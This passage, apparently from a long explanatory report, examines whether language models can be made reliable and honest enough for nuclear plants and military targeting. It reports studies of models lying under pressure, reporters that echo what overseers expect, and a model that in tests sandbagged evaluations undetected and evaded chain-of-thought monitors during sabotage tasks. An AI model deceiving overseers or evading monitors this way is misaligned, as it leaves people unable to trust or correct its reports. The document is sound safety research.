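where N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose 20 per cent of the examples are birthdays that appear once, each person has 364 wrong dates, and there are 100 million examples. With δ at zero, the floor on errors is about 18 per cent. For country capitals, which appear over and over, the share of single appearances is close to zero and so is the floor. Models do in fact rarely get capitals wrong.

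A one-off repair at a plant is closer to the birthdays, but the minimum error rate applies only to facts that the model has to recall. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the body of documents behind the training text. A relief valve's current position is not in any training document. The model has to read it from an instrument, and the theorem about rare facts sets no minimum on how often the model will misread the instrument.

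Models can also get facts wrong that are repeated often. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and servers, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a database would store such items more reliably than a neural network. Some errors about text in the prompt also occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. OpenAI's 2025 preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3, probably because it processes chunks of words and not single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but reasoning cannot supply the details of a repair that nobody wrote down.

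### Marking schemes that reward a guess

Post-training has made models less likely to repeat popular misconceptions. Early models picked these up from their training text, and TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, measured how often models repeated them. Post-training has done less to reduce confident guesses, partly because of how developers score their models.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's chance of being right is c, it scores c points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so even a wild guess raises its expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so the scores affect what a model learns even when they aren't used directly in training.

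OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many false statements.

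The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to include the charge in the question. The developer picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if the model's confidence, c, is greater than the threshold, t. A wrong answer loses 9 points at t = 0.9 and 999 points at t = 0.999.

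| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, t = 0.9 | Average score, t = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | −499 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −49 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9 | −9 |
| 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.5 |

A model that assigns a 99 per cent probability to the relief valve being closed should report that it is closed under the first threshold and abstain under the second. Setting t at 0.999 means that one false report cancels out 999 correct ones. Kalai and colleagues note that the right penalty depends on the use, and that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up load limit for a lift. People who chat with a model rarely state a threshold, but a plant operator could set one in advance and attach it to every question.

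To follow the rule, a model must accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each one the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with the scoring rule written underneath. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The highest threshold tested was 0.9, well below what a reactor would need. The rule appeared only in the models' instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do if its developers had trained it under such penalties from the start.

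The penalties also work only where the people or programs marking the answers can check them. Otherwise, a convincing falsehood earns the point.

### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no training method could eliminate false statements. They treat a language model as a program that gives an output for every input, and they count it as hallucinating if any output differs from the correct one. Their proof uses a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

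We can make one list of all language models at every stage of their training and another of all possible questions. We can then define the truth so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

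The proof defines the truth so that it contradicts the models. The position of a real relief valve isn't chosen that way, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a model must be wrong about relief valves. The theorem is more relevant to problems that are too hard to compute. Xu and colleagues list several, such as certain questions in logic, and a model that always answered them would sometimes have to be wrong.

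Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error, if those questions rarely come up. Suppose the first question comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. If a model is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others, the chance that it gets a user's question wrong is less than one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that suitable training can push the probability of error as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough data of good enough quality.

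A low probability of error is less reassuring in a control room than in a chatbot, because it is an average over all the questions people ask, and emergencies are rare. If emergencies account for one question in a million, a model could be wrong in every emergency and still have a negligible error rate. Good training data are also hardest to find for emergencies.

OpenAI has a simpler reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, which is that a model can abstain. Its preprint describes a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not cover models with access to an outside source such as a database. They still conclude that no model should make safety-critical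 decisions automatically without outside aids such as databases, programmed limits or human control.

The two sides are mostly discussing different kinds of systems. Xu and colleagues consider a general problem solver that must eventually answer questions unlike any in its training, while OpenAI's counterexample is sound but far from complete, as Evans and colleagues define those terms. The theorem therefore gives little support to Khlaaf's view that hallucination is inherent in generative models. But the possibility of a model that abstains doesn't show that anyone has built one that is both reliable and useful.

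### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, runs a test of recalled knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which counts errors and abstentions separately. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, which is the scoring rule above with t at 0.5. Overall scores can range from −100 to 100. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

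Scores have risen fast since then. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 67 per cent of all the questions correctly. Because the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 must have answered about 24 per cent wrongly and abstained on about 9 per cent. So when it did not answer correctly, it gave a false answer nearly three-quarters of the time instead of abstaining. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, it would have scored about −149 points per 100 questions, though nobody had told the model to expect such a penalty.

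A more knowledgeable model is not always a safer one. In April, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57 per cent, but third overall, with a score of 20. These figures imply that it answered about 37 per cent of questions wrongly and abstained on only 6 per cent. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, had already reported that general ability was a poor guide to factual reliability. The older Llama 3.1 405B did well on the test, while some newer models with high intelligence scores did badly.

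The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not get right. The lowest rate in September, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that abstained on the other 99 per cent of those questions. A buyer who looked only at this figure could end up with a model that hardly ever answers.

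None of these percentages predicts how often a model would misreport a valve. The questions are hard, cover general subjects and test memory, whereas in a plant the model would be given the plant's documents and readings. One task in *HalluLens* (2025) is closer to a plant's needs. It asks about things that do not exist and checks whether the model declines to answer. An engineer could run the same test by asking about a valve number that is not in the plant's records.

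### When "I don't know" is also a decision

The scoring rule gives an abstention zero points, which makes sense only if abstaining has no consequences. That is true on a quiz, but during a reactor transient (a sudden change in the plant's conditions), the pressure keeps changing and the equipment continues whatever it was already doing while the model answers "I don't know".

It is easy to add this cost to the rule. Let an error cost L points and an abstention cost a points. Answering then beats abstaining when

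c > (L − a)/(L + 1)

With L at 999 and no penalty for silence, the threshold is 0.999, as before. If silence loses 99 points, the threshold drops to 0.9, and if it loses 499, to 0.5. If silence is as bad as a false answer, any guess is worth making. When silence is penalized, a model with a fixed threshold of 0.999 would withhold likely answers that were worth giving.

Engineers can limit the harm from a model's silence by deciding in advance what happens when it abstains. The plant could treat the relief valve as open, and keep the emergency water running, until another reading showed that the valve was closed. This would have prevented the damage at Three Mile Island. For the building that may be a command post, the default could be not to attack, which might lose the attacker an opportunity but would keep the families inside safe.

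However, a safe default can fail to end the danger. Three Mile Island's reactor took the standard safe action and shut down within seconds, but the core kept producing heat, and the operators had to make decisions about cooling for hours. Similarly, reversing trucks have hit self-driving cars that had stopped as a precaution.

Some situations have no safe default. If radar shows something fast approaching a base, holding fire may let a missile through, and firing may bring down a friendly aircraft. When defenders have 90 seconds, as in the case that Emil Michael put to Anthropic, they have no time to get more information. If the model answers "I don't know", that means holding fire, unless the system is set to fire when in doubt. Training cannot remove this choice and can only make the model's estimate of c more accurate. That estimate has to be accurate for incoming attacks, and there may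 be few examples of those to learn from.

If the training has worked, a model trained to abstain will abstain most in unfamiliar conditions. A plant operator would then get answers during months of routine operation but no answers when the alarms went off. That is much better than a confident falsehood, but the operator would have to handle the emergency without the help that justified buying the model.

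### Ways to reduce errors or flag them

Retrieval is the most common way to reduce errors. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the model can answer from them instead of from memory. A reader can then compare the answer with the passages. Retrieval directly addresses the problem of rare facts, because software that searches a maintenance log can easily find a repair that appears in only one entry.

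*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews one of the few measurements from intelligence work. Allam connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to a collection of documents for public-source investigators. The system was accurate in 92 per cent of its factual statements and correct in 96 per cent of its citations, and its hallucination rate was 4 per cent. On average, about one in six of the top five passages the search returned was irrelevant. Conditions were favourable because Allam had chosen the documents privately and with care. More than twenty of the reviewed papers named hallucination as the main threat to reliability, but the review found no other measurement of it in a system built for this work.

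Retrieval fails if the search misses the right passage, if the model misreads it, or if the document is wrong. A maintenance log might record that a valve was commanded to close but not whether it did. A model that quoted the log accurately would repeat the error of the valve indicator lamp at Three Mile Island. If the search finds nothing, a model that has learned to guess will still guess, according to OpenAI's preprint.

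A second method looks for signs of guessing in the model's own answers. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, it tends to give different answers each time, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. To calculate semantic entropy, software asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how spread out the groups are:

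H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all mean that the valve is closed, H is 0, however differently they put it. If nine mean closed and one means open, H is about 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Above some limit, the system withholds the answer or warns the user.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler check of the same kind on their four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows percentages of all questions, with the errors calculated from the paper's scores.

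| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check cut errors by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two-thirds for the others, but it also lost some correct answers. That loss would deter developers who judge by accuracy alone. For a control room, the remaining errors are more worrying. Gemini 3 Pro still got about one in eight of its remaining answers wrong, and Claude Opus 4.5 more than one in three, even though each model had judged its two attempts consistent. More attempts would catch some of these errors, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. If the only reading available comes from a faulty lamp, the model will answer all ten times that the valve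 is closed, and H will be 0. Repeated questioning also takes time, and there may be little of it during a transient.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, comes with a mathematical guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose a classifier has to label vehicles. Testers take 999 pictures with known labels, which the classifier did not see in training, and give each a score for how badly the true label fits the classifier's output. They sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as a cut-off. For a new picture, the system lists every label that scores no worse than the cut-off. A clear picture might yield only "launcher", and a blurred one "launcher, truck". In general, with n test cases and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,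 and

P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, because a bad classifier produces longer lists. Its main condition is that the new case and the test cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this condition, so the guarantee no longer applies. If all 999 pictures show vehicles in the desert and the new one shows a launcher under snow, the true label may fit far worse than it did in any of the tests, and the cut-off would then exclude it. An enemy can also cause distribution shift deliberately by disguising launchers.

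Even when new cases resemble the test cases, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. Suppose 99 per cent of cases are routine and the sets contain the truth in 96 per cent of those. Overall coverage is then just over 95 per cent, even if the sets miss the truth in every emergency. A stricter guarantee also needs more data. Guaranteeing 99.9 per cent coverage requires at least 999 test cases, and with exactly that many, the cut-off is the worst score among them. With free text, nobody can list all the possible answers. Developers can instead have software remove the least certain claims from a reply, but the guarantee is still an average and still depends on new cases resembling the test cases.

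### What would settle the question

A convincing experiment would start with a model trained under stated penalties and given access to a plant's documents and instruments. Testers would ask it about simulated accidents kept out of its training data, including some with faulty sensors. They would count how many of its answers were false and how often it abstained when the operators needed an answer. At a threshold of 0.999, no more than one answer in a thousand should be false, in both accidents and routine operation. Confirming this rate would take thousands of trials.

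If a model met that standard and still answered most of the urgent questions, Cummings and Khlaaf would lose much of their case against using it in that plant. If its errors stayed rare in routine operation but clustered in the accidents, better training scores would be no reason to trust it there. The experiment is harder to run for intelligence work, because the testers would need files on cases where someone later established the truth. They could not use the Iraqi factory with the baby milk sign, because people still disagree about what it was.

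## Can training make a model report what its supervisors cannot check?

When raters cannot check an answer, training rewards whatever they believe. Suppose they mark 1,000 answers and misjudge 20. A model that always tells the truth earns 980 points, while one that always says what the raters believe earns 1,000. If the raters make no mistakes, both models earn 1,000 and their scores do not distinguish them. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, training then gives an AI no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner believes is true.

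*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately used a weak model to assign rewards. During training, accuracy rose when scored by the weak model but fell when scored by a stronger evaluator.

### A predictor and a reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to get a model to reveal information that it uses but does not report. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they rate highest.

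Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake image in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train it on simple cases where they were sure of the answer.

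This training could produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal information into an answer, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both give the same answers whenever the footage shows people what really happened, so they score equally in training. If the people labelling the cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

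A hypothetical predictor receives every instrument reading in a nuclear plant and forecasts the next hour's readings. Engineers add a reporter and train it on thousands of past episodes in which the relief valve's lamp correctly showed whether the valve was open. One night the valve sticks open while the lamp shows it closed. The predictor forecasts falling pressure and a hot discharge pipe, which makes sense only if steam is escaping.

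| Episode | Lamp | Valve | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: valve closes | closed | closed | "closed" | "closed" |
| Training: valve opens | open | open | "open" | "open" |
| In use: valve sticks, lamp is wrong | closed | open | "open" | "closed" |

The engineers cannot tell from the training episodes which reporter they have. The human simulator would falsely reassure the operators, as the lamp at Three Mile Island did, even though the system contained the information they needed.

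### Why the proposed solutions failed

Installing more sensors is a good answer for a relief valve, because the valve does not choose plans to defeat them. Christiano and colleagues worry more about a capable AI system that searches through huge numbers of plans and finds one that fools every sensor. They look for a training method that would work even then, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. A proposal they reject might still work in practice.

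The first group of proposals tries to improve the training labels. An engineer could secretly cause a fault that colleagues would miss, then label the episode correctly. A reporter that imitated an ordinary operator would lose points. But one that imitated a very thorough engineer, checking for every known fault, would still get full marks. It would fail only on a fault that no engineer understood.

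AI assistants could help people understand more faults, but teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing than training the predictor did. People could instead adopt the predictor's model of the plant. That model might have no part that corresponds to "valve" or "closed", in which case they could not use it to label the answers. ARC's announcement of the report describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

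The second group of proposals leaves the labels alone and penalises features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| What training would penalise | Why it might work | How a human simulator could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary | The dictionary could become longer than the model of human reasoning if the predictor is very complex |
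| Computing time | A translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Human reasoning may be cheap to imitate, while translating from a huge predictor is slow |
| Use of the predictor's final results | It needs the finished footage, while a translator can use earlier steps | What people will believe may be settled before the facts are, as when a thief fixes the camera first |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits only one predictor | It can memorise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
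| Inconsistent answers across cases | Imitated beliefs may conflict from case to case | It can learn to keep its false answers consistent |

Christiano and colleagues regard computing time and consistency as the more promising ideas, and say their argument against the consistency check is far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at about 50 per cent.

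None of this shows that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that the most natural way for a network to answer is to translate the predictor's information. Experiments can at least measure how often real models' statements differ from the information those models hold.

### Honesty under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy. They wrote about 1,500 test cases, each built around a fact that somebody could verify, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They asked each model about the fact three times in neutral terms, with two extra questions where the answer was yes or no, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They also gave the model a task with a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement for an organisation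 that the truth would embarrass. If B is the belief, S the statement made under pressure and T the truth, then

accuracy = P(B = T), honesty = 1 − P(S ≠ B)

Ren and colleagues did not count evasive answers as lies, or cases where the model had no consistent belief. Even so, among the ten leading models whose rates they list, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. No model they show was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases.

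Models trained with more compute were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between training compute and accuracy was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. The correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, and adjusting their internal activations raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Many lies remained with either method.

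These results come from models released by early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often models lie in 2026. The automated scoring also agreed with human labels in only 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150 cases. Some of the lying was also obedience to instructions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, and in one of them the model's instructions privately give it the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. A plant owner could create the same pressure by telling a model to reassure an inspector about a valve that the model has just read as open.

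MASK would miss a human simulator. Ren and colleagues treat a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief, then check whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. A human simulator gives people the answer they expect even without pressure, so it can be wrong from the start and never contradict itself. Detecting this requires some other way to examine the information inside the model.

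### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If this text were faithful, meaning that it described what actually led to the answer, a supervisor could read it and see that the model had noticed the falling pressure.

Researchers have tested in several ways whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one group cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see how much the answer depended on it. Other researchers put a hint in the question, such as the answer the user favours, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning. One study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models that do not reason at length, but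 it used only one kind of hint and one multiple-choice test.

Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether valve A is older than valve B, and yes again when asked whether B is older than A. Someone who read only one of the explanations could find it sound. Models that reason at length did better, but not perfectly.

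Accurate reasoning can also mislead by leaving something out. The text might correctly describe the lamp and the pressurizer level but never mention the discharge pipe temperature, which the model had disregarded. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, or how well someone reading the reasoning can detect a problem. *Lie to Me* reports that monitorability varies sharply between families of models.

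OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. The model's system card calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", as The Stack reported.

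OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and the company also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. These findings therefore do not show that Astra hides its reasoning during ordinary work. But they make clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence that an answer is honest, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

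Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Gizmodo noted that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

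### Reading truth from activations

A probe bypasses the model's words. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for statements they know to be true or false, and fit a set of weights, w, that separates the two groups. For a new statement with activations h, the score is

score = w · h + b

where b is a constant. They measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe tends to get the order backwards.

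Probes score well on cases like those used to fit them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and events in fiction. A probe fitted to one kind generally worked on the others. But when the model lied to please a user, the probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance. The researchers produced those lies by asking the model a science question, then asking it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model changed its answer. An officer who tells a model he already knows what a building is puts it under similar pressure.

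Post-training seems to make lies told to please harder to detect. Ying and colleagues tested probes fitted to other kinds of truth on these lies. The probes scored 0.74 on the version of Llama 70B from before post-training and 0.62 on the finished chat model. This fits the worry about rewarding what raters like, though the experiment did not isolate which part of post-training caused the drop.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what the probes were really responding to. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as an ordinary assistant and others in 15 roles that contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But every false answer came with instructions to play a role, so a probe could succeed by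 detecting the instructions. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answers after the same role-play instructions.

They also ran a formatting test in which the correct answer broke an instruction and the false one obeyed it. For example, if the model was told to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, its text might read "(13)" or "[11]". A probe for truth should score "(13)" higher. The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

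| How the researchers built the probe | Different instructions | Same role-play instructions | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play in which characters lie or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Paired true and false replies to the same instructions | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe, with training cases where truth breaks an instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

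The score of 0.03 means the probe almost always ranked the obedient falsehood above the truth. It had learned to detect compliance, which usually coincided with truth in its training data.

Better training data restored much of the probes' performance. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe's training cases to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, but it also did best on the role-play answers. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also blames narrow training data, and raised detection on unfamiliar writing styles to about 0.98 by varying the style of the examples. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes fitted only while a model was complying scored near zero on a task about a secret bit, while probes fitted to a mixture of compliance and deception scored 1.000. Ying and colleagues also recovered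 strong performance by fitting one probe to all their kinds of truth and lying together.

These repairs depend on knowing which kinds of lie to include. On Gemma 4, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for misleading cues almost perfectly, yet scored 0.17 on the role-play answers under shared instructions. Some other cue, which the researchers have not identified, must have misled the probe.

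A probe also needs labels, and people can only reliably label answers they can check. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions whose answers people could verify and that the model answered correctly when acting as an ordinary assistant. For those questions, the true answer is also the one an informed person would believe, so nobody can tell from a probe's score on them whether it has learned to detect truth or informed belief.

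Suppose a plant used a probe that flagged 95 per cent of false reports and only 5 per cent of true ones. If one report in 1,000 were false, the probe would flag 95 false reports and nearly 5,000 true ones among 100,000 reports. It would help the plant choose which reports to check, but the plant would still need a way to check them.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from the main answer. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after an answer when asked. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and where the model was unsure. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation does not lower the reward for the main answer.

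OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in half the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8 per cent of its violations.

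OpenAI's experiment with a weak judge gave the strongest result. The judge graded both the model's main answers and its confessions, and the model could have fooled it on both. But as the main answers got worse, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happens because a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a coherent false one that will pass the judge.

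This explanation is plausible for the violations OpenAI tested, since the instructions and the answer are both in the record. In one example, the model was told to write sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it put false word counts beside them. Anyone can count the words, and the model confessed. Nobody can check the position of a valve that way. OpenAI also reports that when the model failed to confess, it was usually confused or had not noticed its mistake. A model that had honestly misread the valve would not know it had anything to confess.

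The result comes from OpenAI's own small-scale test of one model, and the company calls it a proof of concept. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adapts the idea by putting the honest reporter in a separate add-on that stays off while the main model answers, so training the reporter cannot alter the main model's behaviour. This avoids a possible drawback of confession training but does not replicate OpenAI's result.

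### Does honesty carry over?

Optimists expect honesty to carry over from questions people can check to questions they can't. Training a model to report its arithmetic errors and the instructions it didn't follow might also make it report an open valve that its supervisors can't check. ARC's simplest proposal relied on the same hope, and Christiano and colleagues rejected it only because it wasn't guaranteed to work.

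The best evidence that such training can work is a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, which *Split Personality Training* summarises. They trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, which the training had not covered. Anthropic researchers found that training for honesty in ordinary chat could improve a model's reports about itself. OpenAI's confession tests also used situations unlike those in training. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of the situation that had pressured it to lie, its account of whether it had lied matched their scoring in 83.6 per cent of cases.

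Using probes, Ying and colleagues found a direction in the activations that tracked truth across all their subject areas. But shifting a smaller Llama model's activations along that direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while directions specific to one subject area mostly helped a little. A shared signal for truth may therefore be useful for monitoring without giving trainers a way to make the model honest in every subject area.

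In all these experiments, the researchers had to know the mistakes, the hidden objectives and the true answers to score the results. The experiments therefore showed honesty spreading only between things people could check. That is better than no spread, but a model that had learned to say whatever a well-informed examiner would accept might have done equally well.

### A test that keeps the truth from the trainers

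Experimenters could tell the direct translator apart from the human simulator if they knew more than the people who train the model. They could use a plant simulator that records the true position of every valve, but show only the control panel to the engineers who label the training episodes. The model would receive all the raw readings, including some that the panel leaves out.

The test episodes would contain faults that don't show on the panel but leave traces in the raw readings. Before asking about a valve, the experimenters would confirm that the model had the relevant information by checking that it correctly forecast the effects of the escaping steam. They would then count how often it still reported the valve closed, which a human simulator would do nearly every time and a direct translator almost never.

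The trend would matter as much as the first result. If larger models kept reporting what they had detected, even as the experimenters showed the labelling engineers less and less, the optimists would have good evidence that honesty carries over to what supervisors cannot check. If the models instead reported what the panel showed, a plant owner would need training labels based on the actual state of the valves, and would have no reason to trust the model about faults without such labels. The result would also be less convincing if the model could recognise that it was in a test.

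Intelligence agencies could run a smaller version with old cases whose facts came out later. Analysts would label the training cases using only the files available at the time, while the experimenters withheld the later findings. The experimenters would look for cases in which the analysts had missed signs in the files that a supposed command post was a block of flats. They would then check whether the model pointed out those signs or repeated the analysts' conclusion.

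## Can the required reliability be shown by testing or proof?

Testing can show that a model is moderately reliable in conditions like those of the test, but it would take impractically long to show the reliability expected of aircraft flight controls. Mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once, but so far it works only on neural networks far smaller than a language model. Whether these limits rule out using a model depends on how reliable it must be in its role.

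### The reliability that safety functions need

The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests that traffic lights could need SIL 1, the least strict, while an aircraft's fly-by-wire controls would need SIL 4.

The standard sets its limits in two forms. Equipment that shuts down a reactor acts only when something goes wrong, so its limit is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. Flight controls work all the time, so their limit is a number of failures per hour. The table gives the upper limit for each level and the amount of failure-free operation needed to support it at 95 per cent confidence, as calculated by Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

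| Level | Failures per demand, fewer than | Failure-free demands needed | Failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Each band's lower limit is the next band's upper limit, and SIL 4's lower limit is one failure in 100,000 demands or one in a billion hours. When a language model answers operators' questions, each question is a demand and each false answer is a failure.

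### The rule of three

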